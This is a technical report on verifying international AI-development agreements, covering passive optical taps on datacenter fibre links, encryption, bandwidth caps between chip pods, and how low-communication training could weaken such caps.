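Transceivers are less scarce, but demand for them would also be high. Refitting the storage and scale-out links of one unit takes 640 transceivers, which comes to 37.5 million for the smaller stock of chips and 250 million for the larger. Forecast production of 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s models in 2026 is about 71 million. The refitting totals are worst cases because many links already use single-mode fibre. Newer chips also do more computation per network link, so the number of links should grow more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents.

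nacicankaya's reply is to phase the taps in. Edge taps would come first, storage taps within months or a year, and scale-out taps over several years, as production grew. nacicankaya also argues that low demand, more than any basic manufacturing limit, has kept the output of optical switches down. The reply works well for storage taps, which don't need an optical switch. For scale-out taps it leaves several years in which the verifier would have to manage without most of the evidence that makes internal taps attractive, unless engineers find a cheaper way to sample light.

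### Encrypted internal links

A splitter copies encrypted data as easily as unencrypted data, but the verifier needs the key to match the copy to a calculation. Verification therefore depends on whether the operator has the key.

The server's own software often holds the key for each session, so the operator can save it and disclose it later, as at the edge. Baker and colleagues would disclose the keys only to chips that the host state oversees, so the verifier could run its checks without taking the keys away.

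Confidential computing is harder to deal with. It is a set of hardware features that shields a customer's data even from the machine's owner, and it keeps the keys inside a protected part of the chip. If the chip discards the keys after each session, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them, and the recording stays unreadable even if the host state wants to cooperate.

nacicankaya considers this an exception for now. In the April 2026 version of the note, NVIDIA is moving towards encryption across its processors and NVLink, while Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips do not encrypt the links between accelerators. nacicankaya expected efficient encryption of RDMA traffic to need at least NVIDIA's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell.

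An agreement could require operators to leave tapped links unencrypted. nacicankaya argues that customers would still have protection, because edge taps would reveal an operator who sent their data out of the building. But confidential computing also keeps the operator from reading the data inside the building, which an edge tap can't do. An active tap that decrypted and re-encrypted the traffic might allow inspection while keeping the links encrypted, but it would add complexity and probably some delay.

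The conflict may sharpen if an agreement also demands strong protection against espionage. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya's report on a verification workshop, identifies encrypted network traffic as a possible crux under Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable states. If that standard required encryption with keys that the operator couldn't export, taps between servers could still record how much data passed and when, but not what it was.

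## The case for measuring traffic volume instead of copying traffic

A verifier who only needs to know whether a cluster is training a large model may not have to read its traffic. Training across thousands of chips moves far more data between them than serving a finished model does, so the verifier can distinguish the two by volume alone. A byte count reveals no code, prompts or model weights, and it works on encrypted links. The verifier could also cap the volume, so that a large training run would take too long to be worth attempting.

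Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, worked out such a cap in detail in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They drew on Kulp and colleagues' 2024 proposal for a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast connections to each other that nobody can easily join to other chips. Scher and Thiergart would get a similar result with networking equipment, which operators could add to chips already in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypted connections between components as another way to confirm or limit how many accelerators work together.

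### Pods and the links between them

The operator divides the cluster into pods and caps the speed of all traffic between them. Chips in the same pod still communicate at full speed. The cap hardly affects serving, because a pod can receive a prompt and return an answer without data from the other pods. But in large-scale training, each pod usually has its own copy of the model, and the pods must combine their gradients after every step.

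Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 H100 chips, the group size Meta used for most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B. A much smaller pod would serve large models inefficiently, and a much larger one could do serious training by itself. They would allow 1 Mb/s in each direction between pods, 1/400,000 of what a 400 Gb/s link carries, to make large training runs take about 100 times as long. They offer these numbers as an illustration, since a real limit would need input from AI developers.

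A full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB at two bytes per gradient. Suppose each pod sends a full set to a central server after every training step, which takes about 6.2 seconds, and receives the average back. With both directions running at once and no overhead, the transfer would take 16 seconds over a single 400 Gb/s link, 0.13 seconds over 128 such links (one per chip), and 75 days at 1 Mb/s.

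An evader would use low-communication training. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps before the pods average their changes. The pods can also compress what they send. Based on published experiments, Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader could exchange updates 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time.

| | Ordinary training | Low-communication training |
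|---|---|---|
| Data per exchange, each way | 810 GB | 8.1 GB |
| Computation between exchanges | 6.2 seconds | 620 seconds |
| Transfer over one 400 Gb/s link | 16 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Transfer at 1 Mb/s | 75 days | 18 hours |
| Slowdown under the cap | About 1,000,000 times | About 100 times |

These figures are calculated, and the last row assumes the pods keep computing while data is in transit. A three-month run using low-communication training would take about 26 years under the cap.

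The evader could also split the model's layers among the pods, which would then pass activations to each other. Scher and Thiergart calculate that with 128 pods and a model designed for the purpose, the cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression multiplied that by 100, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

### How low the cap can go

The cap has to leave enough room for serving. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod reading prompts at full speed takes in 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 kB/s, which fits under a cap of 125 kB/s (1 Mb/s). Newer equipment needs a higher cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the traffic of a 72-GPU pod serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, at about 1.4 MB/s. A cap that high would slow the low-communication run in the table by a factor of only nine.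 But newer chips also finish training steps sooner, so they need to exchange updates faster, which restores some of the gap between training and serving traffic.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, sets the cap at 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 GPUs to leave room for images and the packaging around text. At that speed, the 8.1 GB exchange takes 65 seconds. The pods would have 620 seconds of computation in which to complete it, so the cap wouldn't slow the run.

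Lucid Computing instead targets the training of models with about 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for today's largest. Training one would take the memory of 16 to 36 pods, depending on which kinds of memory count. A router would also assign incoming requests to pods at random, so that an evader couldn't easily send intermediate results to the right pod. Lucid Computing claims that training would then take at least 350 times as long. An AI system generated the analysis behind that figure, which falls to as little as 25 if the host state can choose which pods share a router. The company has not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it.

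### A device that both sides can accept

Scher and Thiergart describe networking equipment with a physical switch that limits its bandwidth to either 1 Mb/s or 400 Gb/s. Inspectors could see which setting it was on, and cameras could watch it between visits. Inspectors would also have to check the cables and rule out hidden radio links, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. Scher and Thiergart think all this could be ready in under two years.

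The fast setting is necessary because loading Llama's weights at 1 Mb/s would also take 75 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest opening the link occasionally, for example every 48 hours. To keep the pods from exchanging gradients during that window, they propose first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which confirms that the agreement allows them.

The verifier has to trust that the device doesn't let extra data through, and the host state has to trust that the device doesn't leak secrets or interfere with the work. Lucid Computing suggests putting two devices in series, one made by each side. Traffic could then never exceed the lower of the two limits, even if one side had tampered with its own device. The host state could encrypt everything before it reached either device, because neither would need to read the contents. The host state would still need a remedy if the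 verifier's device cut the link.

A meter also does much less work than a recorder. When Amodo tested hashing on a 400 Gb/s link with ordinary 1,500-byte packets, the fastest method needed 48 of a server's 64 processor threads to keep up, so each link would need something like a full server. A meter only adds up packet lengths, and a limiter only holds packets back. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has also prototyped a limiter for individual server trays.

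Because the cap is in replaceable equipment, states could loosen it if they later decided that large training runs were safe. For the same reason, a host state that left the agreement could soon restore its cluster to full speed.

### What the MIRI study measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small test of the idea on 30 July 2026. Aaron Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, supervised it, so the test is not an independent check on his earlier proposal.

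The experiment linked two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud over 100 Gb/s Ethernet. Each server had two A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, and ran software that reported its traffic every 15 seconds. During ordinary training of two models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, the servers exchanged 2 to 3 GB/s on average. Answering text prompts with Llama 2 70B produced about 10 kB/s, at least 200,000 times less.

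Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s for this cluster, which they say would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Image generation came closest to the limit, with bursts of about 700 kB/s. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took longer to compute.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The updates still travelled in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the alert threshold of 1 MB/s, so the monitor detected them.

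The result is encouraging, but it covers four GPUs, small models and a basic version of DiLoCo. The text model ran on a single server, whereas commercial services often spread one model over many. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". Any counter in the host state's equipment has the same weakness. The software's 15-second readings could miss short bursts, so they added an alert for traffic above 2 GB in an hour. A hard limit avoids the sampling problem because it restricts traffic whether or not anyone is measuring.

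### Training that needs less communication

Progress in low-communication training is the main threat to the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also from MIRI, makes the most detailed case. Rahman simulates training across many small sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s and an ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connection. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations this way costs about three times as much as in a single cluster, or $31 million in hardware. The model would be only as good as one trained normally with 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because the small sites lack the memory for a model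 of the ideal size. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, but one key input comes from a real training run. That run, which trained the 72-billion-weight model Covenant-72B, compressed its updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality.

These results are less damaging to a strict cap than they first appear. Rahman asks whether a verifier can safely ignore small sites with 100 Mb/s internet connections, which are 100 times faster than what Scher and Thiergart would allow between pods. Scher and Thiergart's calculation already assumes the evader can cut traffic 10,000-fold, so it allows for a hundredfold saving.

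Further progress in training algorithms would still weaken the cap. If an evader combined Covenant's compression with 500 steps between exchanges, the slowdown in the Llama example would drop from about 100 to 14. Infrequent exchanges do make training less effective, and Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment with a 1.1-billion-weight model in which 500 steps did worse than 125. But nobody knows how far better algorithms could reduce that penalty. With published methods, the cap is a serious obstacle at around 1 Mb/s and a weak one at 1 Gb/s unless memory limits back it up. Rahman wants clusters above a certain amount of memory to be registered, and *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters.

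### Reinforcement learning and single pods

Some training looks like serving from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and it is the same work as answering users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a bandwidth cap would stop reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that bandwidth limits alone might barely slow it, and that verifiers would also need measures such as frequent memory wipes, accurate reruns of outputs or proof that declared work uses nearly all the computing power.

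A cap also has no effect on training that fits inside one pod. Lucid Computing assumes that a 72-GPU rack can train at 2.88 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that speed, one rack would take 40 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the training limit in a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. In a little over four months, it would match the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

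Smaller pods would help, but they would make large models slower and more expensive to serve, and manufacturers are building bigger copper-wired pods. A cap therefore suits an agreement aimed at the largest training runs better than one with a low threshold.

### Volume and content compared

A volume figure can't show which model a pod is running. An agreement might allow a host state to serve some models but not others, and an approved model and a banned one could produce the same number of bytes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more broadly that even an accurate figure for the split between training and serving reveals little about compliance. Captured content is much more specific. In Cankaya's system, it would identify each forward pass (each run of data through a model) and link it to the hardware that did the work and the time it ran.

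Getting that detail requires stored traffic, secure reruns and an allowance for rounding differences. A cap needs none of these, so states could probably install one sooner. Lucid Computing presents its design as a first phase, to be followed by taps and reruns.

A strict cap would also make the second phase easier. One direction of a link capped at 1 Mb/s can carry at most 10.8 GB a day, so a 20-terabyte drive could store about five years of its traffic. At 400 Gb/s, the same drive would fill in less than seven minutes.

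## Can a 400 or 800 Gb/s fibre link spare enough light for a passive tap?

A passive tap reduces the light reaching a link's own receiver and sends very little to the verifier's. On single-mode links with 100 Gb/s lanes, calculations suggest that a splitter can take 5 or 10% of the light and leave the production link within its standard budget, though sometimes only barely. Most multimode links don't have that much margin in their calculated budgets. At 200 Gb/s per lane, the copy is so faint that the verifier would probably have to amplify it.

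### How a splitter divides the light

A fibre carries most of its light in the core, but some travels in the glass just outside. To make a fused splitter, a manufacturer heats two fibres side by side and stretches them until the cores are thin and close enough for light to leak from one to the other. If the fibres are identical, the share that crosses is sin²(κL), where L is the length of the narrow section and κ is the strength of the leak. About 5% crosses when κL is 0.23, and half when it is 0.79. A planar splitter divides light on a small glass chip, in which one channel branches into two.

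The split is less predictable in multimode fibre because it depends partly on how the laser fills the core. Light on paths near the edge of the core leaks more easily than light near the centre. Mission Critical Magazine's *Optical Taps and Data Analytics* adds that measuring lost power does not reveal other damage, such as jitter and differences in delay between the paths. Engineers have to count bit errors to find that damage.

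A tap on a parallel link has to split every fibre, because error correction can't restore a missing lane. A 400 Gb/s Ethernet transmitter groups its data into blocks of 544 ten-bit symbols, 30 of which are for error correction, and distributes them across the four lanes. The receiver can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in a block. A monitor on a single lane would miss 408 of the 544 symbols in each block, far more than the code can restore.

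Some links are easier to copy. Corning's *Optical power strength loss?*, a white paper from a manufacturer of fibre and taps, describes a breakout mode in which a 400 Gb/s module works as four separate 100 Gb/s links. Each lane then carries whole packets, so a monitor can read one lane without the others. Duplex modules such as 400G-FR4 send four wavelengths down one fibre, so a single splitter copies all four lanes in that direction. Cubro's *Optical TAPs* lists a commercial tap for this type of link.

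### What each split costs

Engineers measure optical loss in decibels (dB), because losses in decibels can simply be added up. A loss of 3 dB is half the light, and a loss of 10 dB is nine-tenths of it. For either leg of an ideal splitter,

loss = −10 log<sub>10</sub>(share of the light sent to that leg).

A 90/10 splitter sends 90% of the light to the live leg, a loss of 0.46 dB, and 10% to the monitor leg, a loss of 10 dB. nacicankaya allows another 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for two fusion splices, which join fibres by melting their ends together.

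| Split (live/monitor) | Live leg, ideal | Live leg, installed | Monitor leg, ideal | Monitor leg, installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.55 dB | 1.85 dB | 5.23 dB | 5.53 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | 0.76 dB | 10.00 dB | 10.30 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | 0.52 dB | 13.01 dB | 13.31 dB |

Real products come close to these figures. *Optical Network Tapping*, from the cabling manufacturer Siemon, lists a maximum loss of 2.10 dB on the live leg and 5.80 dB on the monitor leg for a single-mode 70/30 splitter.

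Moving from a 50/50 to a 90/10 split reduces loss on the live leg by about 2.5 dB and increases it on the monitor leg by 7 dB. That can be a good trade for a verifier, who can put a specialised receiver on the monitor leg but has to leave the host state's transceiver on the live leg.

### A 400GBASE-DR4 link

IEEE 802.3, the Ethernet standard, allows 3.0 dB of loss on a 400GBASE-DR4 link, the 500-metre single-mode type. This is the difference between two power limits that Corning quotes from the standard. The weakest permitted transmitter sends −2.9 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) per lane, and the receiver has to work at −5.9 dBm. nacicankaya notes that the allowance drops to 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light.

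nacicankaya assumes a loss of 0.35 dB at each connection between multi-fibre plugs and 0.4 dB per kilometre of fibre. A direct cable has two connections, one at each transceiver. A link through two patch panels, as in NVIDIA's reference design, has four. At the full 500 metres, the calculation looks like this:

| | Two connections | Four connections |
|---|---|---|
| Standard budget | 3.00 dB | 3.00 dB |
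| Connections | −0.70 dB | −1.40 dB |
| 500 metres of fibre | −0.20 dB | −0.20 dB |
| Left before the tap | 2.10 dB | 1.40 dB |
| Left after a 50/50 tap | −1.21 dB | −1.91 dB |
| Left after a 70/30 tap | 0.25 dB | −0.45 dB |
| Left after a 90/10 tap | 1.34 dB | 0.64 dB |
| Left after a 95/5 tap | 1.58 dB | 0.88 dB |

A 50/50 tap exceeds the budget on both links. A 70/30 tap fits on the two-connection link, but a single dirty connector could use up the remaining 0.25 dB. The 90/10 and 95/5 taps fit on both links, with less than 1 dB to spare on the four-connection one. nacicankaya calls these two ratios feasible with either type of cabling, but also classes any margin under 1.5 dB as marginal. In this example, only the 95/5 tap on the two-connection link has at least 1.5 dB to spare.

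The result also depends on whether the plugs at the transceivers count as connections. Siemon leaves them out of its loss calculations. Without them, the link through two patch panels has only two connections, so the left-hand column applies to it, and a direct cable has 0.7 dB more to spare than the table shows. A 50/50 tap would still exceed the loss budget.

The figures in the table are for splitters spliced into the fibres. A plug-in tap is quicker to install, but it replaces two splices with two connections, which adds another 0.6 dB of loss. On the four-connection link, a 90/10 tap would leave only 0.04 dB to spare. Operators can avoid the extra connections by building the splitters into a patch panel that the link already uses. Mission Critical Magazine describes an integrated tap with nearly three times the reach of the traditional separate design.

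An operator can also leave more light for a tap by using longer-range optics on a short link. The 400G-FR4 standard, designed for 2 kilometres, allows 4.0 dB of loss. On a 500-metre link with four connections, a 90/10 tap would leave about 1.6 dB to spare, and the link would need two splitters instead of eight.

### Multimode links and 800 Gb/s modules

400GBASE-SR8, the eight-lane multimode standard, allows about 1.9 dB of loss over 100 metres. At nacicankaya's figure of 3 dB per kilometre, 50 metres of fibre loses 0.15 dB. Two connections then leave 1.05 dB, enough for a 95/5 tap with 0.53 dB to spare or a 90/10 tap with 0.29 dB to spare. Four connections leave only 0.35 dB, which is less than any tap in the table needs. A 70/30 tap would exceed the budget even with no connection losses. nacicankaya therefore rules out passive taps on multimode links except at 95/5 with direct cabling.

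Operators of such links can replace the multimode optics, accept less visibility or find another way to copy the signal. nacicankaya suggests copying the electrical signal with a device placed between the transceiver and its socket in the server, but describes the idea as speculative.

Many 800 Gb/s modules use the same 100 Gb/s lanes as DR4, so the calculation for each fibre is the same, although tapping a full port on NVIDIA's twin-port module takes sixteen splitters. A newer generation uses 200 Gb/s lanes, so 800 Gb/s needs only four fibres in each direction. Copying the link then takes fewer splitters, but the receivers on the monitor legs need more light.

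The optical links in Google's TPU pods send light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength. According to nacicankaya, a tap would need circulators, which separate light by direction but add a lot of loss. The pods' optical switches already use up much of the loss budget. A pod can hold more than 9,000 TPUs, so a large training run could stay inside one, and passive taps on the links between pods would miss it.

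### Why vendors sell taps that exceed the budget

Vendors sell taps for fast links that divert much more of the light than the 10% taken by a 90/10 split. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* describes a range for both types of fibre, with speeds up to 400 Gb/s and ratios from 50:50 to 90:10. Garland Technology's *Passive Fiber Network TAPs* advertises speeds up to 800 Gb/s and both types of fibre, but doesn't make clear which speeds are available on each type. Siemon says 50/50 is the most common ratio today because it suits links faster than 10 Gb/s.

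These taps can lose more light than the multimode standard allows for a whole link. NETCOR's *40/100G BiDi TAP Modules* gives a maximum loss of 3.8 dB on each leg of a multimode 50/50 tap, twice the SR8 budget. Siemon calculates that a 100-metre multimode link with a 70/30 tap and low-loss parts throughout loses at most 3.20 dB on the live leg and 7.00 dB on the monitor leg. If the link performs badly, Siemon suggests trying another vendor's transceivers.

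The products are consistent with nacicankaya's calculation because a standard budget assumes the weakest transmitter and the least sensitive receiver that the standard permits. A link within the budget should therefore work with any compliant pair. Most transceivers are better than that, and a vendor can sell a tap that works with typical ones. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* confirms that the standards were not designed for the extra loss of a tap. It also shows how much budgets have shrunk since 1982, when 10 Mb/s Ethernet had 12.5 dB.

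Corning measured how far typical performance exceeds the guarantee. Its engineers connected 400 Gb/s transceivers from several vendors through a 50:50 tap, each at half its rated distance. They then added loss with an adjustable attenuator until the link failed, which they defined as 2.4 wrong bits in 10,000, roughly the most that the error correction can handle.

All thirteen links in the published results worked, with losses of 4.0 to 7.0 dB from the tap and fibre. They could lose another 4.3 to 9.1 dB before failing. One DR4 receiver worked without bit errors at −11.0 dBm, 5.1 dB below the standard's limit. The results are headed "DR4", but Corning also tested modules with ranges of 2 and 10 kilometres, so it is unclear how many of the thirteen links used ordinary DR4 optics.

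Corning also tested three 100 Gb/s multimode transceivers with a 50:50 tap and 50 metres of fibre, and all three had at least 4.7 dB to spare. Each used two 50 Gb/s lanes, the same lane speed as SR8. This makes the vendors' claims for 400 Gb/s multimode links more plausible, but the white paper includes no test of a 400 Gb/s multimode module.

Corning has a commercial interest in the result and tested only a few modules in a laboratory. But the margins are large enough that a 90/10 tap would probably work on most healthy single-mode links. Some multimode links may also tolerate a tap, but the verifier would have to measure each one, and again whenever the operator changed a transceiver.

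### Weak links in a large fleet

A link fails when any one of its lanes does, so typical performance isn't enough for a whole cluster. The 256 scale-out links in the running example contain 2,048 lanes, counting both directions. If 1% of them were close to failure, each unit would have about 20 weak lanes. Thirteen laboratory results are weak evidence of how common such lanes are.

*Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* (John et al., 2025) has the best fleet data. According to nacicankaya, it reports the lowest power received at each receiver during a day, for one representative type of optics. The value labelled P1, presumably the first percentile, was −3.42 dBm, and a long tail extended below −8 dBm. A tap would lower the whole distribution. nacicankaya expects even the 0.5 dB that a 90/10 tap takes from the live leg to cause a measurable rise in failures, especially as lasers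 weaken with age, and so prefers a 95/5 tap.

That conclusion is an inference from links without taps. It fits the shape of the data, but the size of the effect depends on how many receivers are within half a decibel of failure, which nacicankaya doesn't report. The operator could reduce the risk by checking received power before installation and replacing the weakest transceivers or cleaning their connectors. A record of faults from before the installation would help the two sides settle arguments about whether the taps caused later faults.

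Even a brief link fault can hold up thousands of accelerators, because none can start the next training step until the gradients from all of them have arrived. If the software times out, the job has to restart from its last checkpoint. Meta therefore proposes counting interruptions per year, the Annual Interruption Rate, as well as failed parts. Cisco says that faster transceivers in AI networks have tighter signal margins and are more sensitive to dust and heat, while training runs keep them under heavy load for weeks or months.

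### Reading the monitor leg

A 90/10 or 95/5 tap keeps most of the light on the production link, leaving the verifier with a weaker copy. nacicankaya assumes that a typical DR4 transmitter sends 0 to +3 dBm per lane. The monitor leg then receives −10 to −7 dBm from a 90/10 tap, or −13 to −10 dBm from a 95/5 tap. These powers are optical modulation amplitudes (OMA), the difference between the brightest and dimmest signal levels.

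The usual detector is a PIN photodiode. nacicankaya cites a receiver by Chen and colleagues (2024) that worked down to −9.7 dBm at 56 billion symbols a second (56 GBaud), slightly faster than a 100 Gb/s lane. It needed equalisation circuitry to sharpen the blurred signal. A simpler receiver by Okamoto and colleagues worked only down to about −6 dBm.

An avalanche photodiode is more sensitive because a high voltage makes each electron freed by the light knock others loose. This usually improves sensitivity by 5 to 8 dB. Manufacturers already build avalanche photodiodes into 400G-ER4 transceivers for long links, and one such transceiver works with light as weak as −12.1 dBm.

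The best result nacicankaya found for a PIN receiver at 112 GBaud, the symbol rate of a 200 Gb/s lane, is −4.8 dBm, by Declercq and colleagues (2025).

| Receiver | Sensitivity | Margin with a 90/10 tap | Margin with a 95/5 tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN with equalisation, 100 Gb/s lane | −9.7 dBm | −0.3 to +2.7 dB | −3.3 to −0.3 dB |
| Avalanche photodiode, 100 Gb/s lane | −12.1 dBm | +2.1 to +5.1 dB | −0.9 to +2.1 dB |
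| PIN with equalisation, 200 Gb/s lane | −4.8 dBm | −5.2 to −2.2 dB | −8.2 to −5.2 dB |

Each margin is the power on the monitor leg minus the receiver's sensitivity. Splices and imperfections in the splitter would reduce it by another 0.3 dB. The calculation also leaves out any loss in the optical switch that selects links in nacicankaya's scale-out design, which would reduce the margin further.

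At 100 Gb/s per lane, an avalanche photodiode with a 90/10 tap looks practical. The 95/5 tap that nacicankaya prefers for the production link works only if the transmitter is fairly strong. The standard permits transmitters weaker than the assumed range, and the host state chooses the modules, so an agreement might need to set a minimum transmit power.

The splitter's position also affects the margin. The figures assume that it is right next to the transmitter. At the far end of a 500-metre link with four connections, the light would already have lost more than 1 dB. Each direction's splitter should therefore go next to its transmitter, which puts the two splitters at opposite ends of the link, so the monitoring equipment has to collect fibres from both ends.

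A monitor that receives too little light will miss packets that the production link delivers. Because those packets reached their destination, the servers don't resend them, and the verifier's record has gaps. If the gaps are frequent, the verifier can't easily tell a poor signal from an attempt to hide something.

At 200 Gb/s per lane, a PIN receiver would need a larger share of the light than at 100 Gb/s. A 70/30 tap would give it a margin of −0.4 to +2.6 dB, about the same as a 90/10 tap gives at 100 Gb/s. But if the link budget were still 3.0 dB, the 70/30 tap would leave the live leg only 0.25 dB in the two-connection example. nacicankaya therefore considers amplification necessary at this speed, which matters for future 1.6 Tb/s modules and for optics built into the switch package.

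The options include semiconductor amplifiers and bismuth-doped fibre, which strengthen light at 1,310 nm, the wavelength DR4 uses. nacicankaya puts the cost at hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link the verifier reads simultaneously, depending on the technology. An amplifier strengthens the noise along with the signal and adds some of its own, and nacicankaya leaves open whether the amplified signal would be clean enough to read.

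For multimode fibre, nacicankaya finds no amplifier suitable for fast PAM4 signals at the usual wavelength of 850 nm. An ordinary receiver for a 100 Gb/s multimode lane needs −4.6 dBm, and a specialised one might gain 1 to 2 dB. Even with the full 2 dB, a 95/5 tap would need a transmitter power of at least +6.4 dBm, well above what inexpensive multimode lasers produce. A 50/50 tap splits the light equally, so an ordinary transceiver can read the copy. However, it takes 3 dB from the live link, which multimode links can spare only when their transceivers are much better than the standard requires.

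### Prototypes so far

Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that the company Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built prototypes with physical taps, but give no figures for lost light or bit errors. Amodo mentions its earlier analysis of tap technology, but its hashing tests did not measure optical loss. The first test ran over a copper cable with no splitter.

The evidence for optical tapping therefore consists of component measurements, Corning's laboratory tests and calculations that combine them. A more direct test, which does not appear to have been published, would install 90/10 and 95/5 taps on several hundred links in a working cluster, compare link interruptions before and after, and count the packets missing from the copies.

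## Do copper racks and co-packaged optics close off tap points?

Copper racks remove tap points because their links carry no light to split. Co-packaged and linear-drive optics mostly preserve them, because they change the equipment at the ends of a fibre, while a splitter goes in the fibre itself. Google's TPU pods are harder to tap because their fibres have very little light to spare.

### Tapping a copper link

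A fast electrical signal is more easily disrupted than light in a fibre. It travels as a wave along a carefully matched pair of wires, and any extra wire joined to the pair reflects part of the wave. These reflections distort the symbols that follow.

The signal also arrives very weak. nacicankaya gives a loss of up to 45 dB for the newest copper links, which run at about 200 Gb/s per lane, so as little as one part in 30,000 of the power reaches the receiver. A digital signal processor there recovers the original symbols. A copy would need the same processing to be readable, so a copper tap has to contain a powered receiver.

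nacicankaya describes two ways to build one. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, NVLink traffic passes through switch chips, which already turn the electrical signal back into ordinary bits. A modified switch chip could copy a sample of those bits to a monitoring output. This would add no delay to the production traffic and take up little space on the chip, about as much as the circuits that manufacturers include for testing. But the design belongs to NVIDIA, and nobody else can change it.

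The other option is a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal, recovers the bits and sends out a fresh copy. A retimer inserted in a copper link could also send the recovered bits to the verifier. Standard retimers have no output for this, so manufacturers would have to add one. nacicankaya expected one suitable model, Credo's Blue Heron, to enter production in the third quarter of 2026.

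Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, roughly the time a signal takes to travel 12 metres of cable, which is several times the length of a link inside a rack. Data going from one GPU to another through a switch crosses two links, so retimers on both would add about 120 nanoseconds. Retimers for higher data rates will probably add more because they process the signal more heavily.

nacicankaya expects either kind of copper tap to be costly and complex, with at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. The switch chip looks like the better place technically, but the verifier would then depend on an American company, which a rival of the United States may not accept. Encryption could defeat a retimer in any case. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* says that NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, can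 encrypt its high-speed links at full speed.

### What fits inside one rack

The NVLink network in a GB200 NVL72 rack can carry 130 terabytes a second. The rack's 72 scale-out cards, at 400 Gb/s each, can carry 7.2 terabytes a second counting both directions, so about 95% of the capacity for exchanging data between GPUs is on copper. With 800 Gb/s cards, as in Cisco's GB300 design, the figure is 90%. The share of actual traffic on copper depends on the job and on how the operator divides it among the racks.

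A rack's memory limits the size of the model it can train alone. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weight, its gradient and the running averages used to update it. The table applies this figure to the memory sizes that nacicankaya lists. Its training times are based on Lucid Computing's assumed speed of 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per GPU.

| Rack | Memory | Largest model by memory | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
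|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.5 TB | 0.8 trillion weights | 13 months |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 21 TB | 1.3 trillion weights | 13 months |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (announced) | about 150 TB | 9.4 trillion weights | 50 days |

These are rough calculations. They leave no memory for activations, and the newer GPUs should be faster than the table assumes. StorageReview expected production shipments of the Vera Rubin rack to begin in autumn 2026.

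nacicankaya claims that a single NVL576 rack could train what counts as a frontier model today, but gives no calculation. The memory figure supports the claim. The speed is more doubtful, because at the rate in the table a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than 16 months. A host state in a hurry would have to use several racks, and their gradients would cross the scale-out fibres.

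Secretly serving a model is much easier to fit in a single rack. At one byte per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1 fill only 5% of a GB200 rack's memory. Taps on the scale-out network might record none of this work, so the verifier would have to rely on the edge and storage taps to catch it.

### Co-packaged optics

In a conventional switch, the electrical signal crosses a circuit board from the switch chip to a pluggable module at the faceplate, and the module converts it to light. NVIDIA puts the electrical loss on this path at 22 dB. Co-packaged optics shorten the path by moving the conversion to an optical engine beside the switch chip in the same package. The electrical loss falls to about 4 dB, which saves power but does not change the optical budget of the fibre outside the switch.

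Co-packaged optics eliminate the removable module and the electrical port it plugged into. At the switch end, this rules out nacicankaya's idea of copying the electrical signal between a transceiver and its socket. The operator also can't replace a weak transceiver if a tap pushes a link too close to failure. The laser can still be replaced because NVIDIA keeps it in a separate unit. According to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*, 18 laser units serve the 144 ports of NVIDIA's first co-packaged switch, the Q3450-LD, so one fading unit could dim eight ports.

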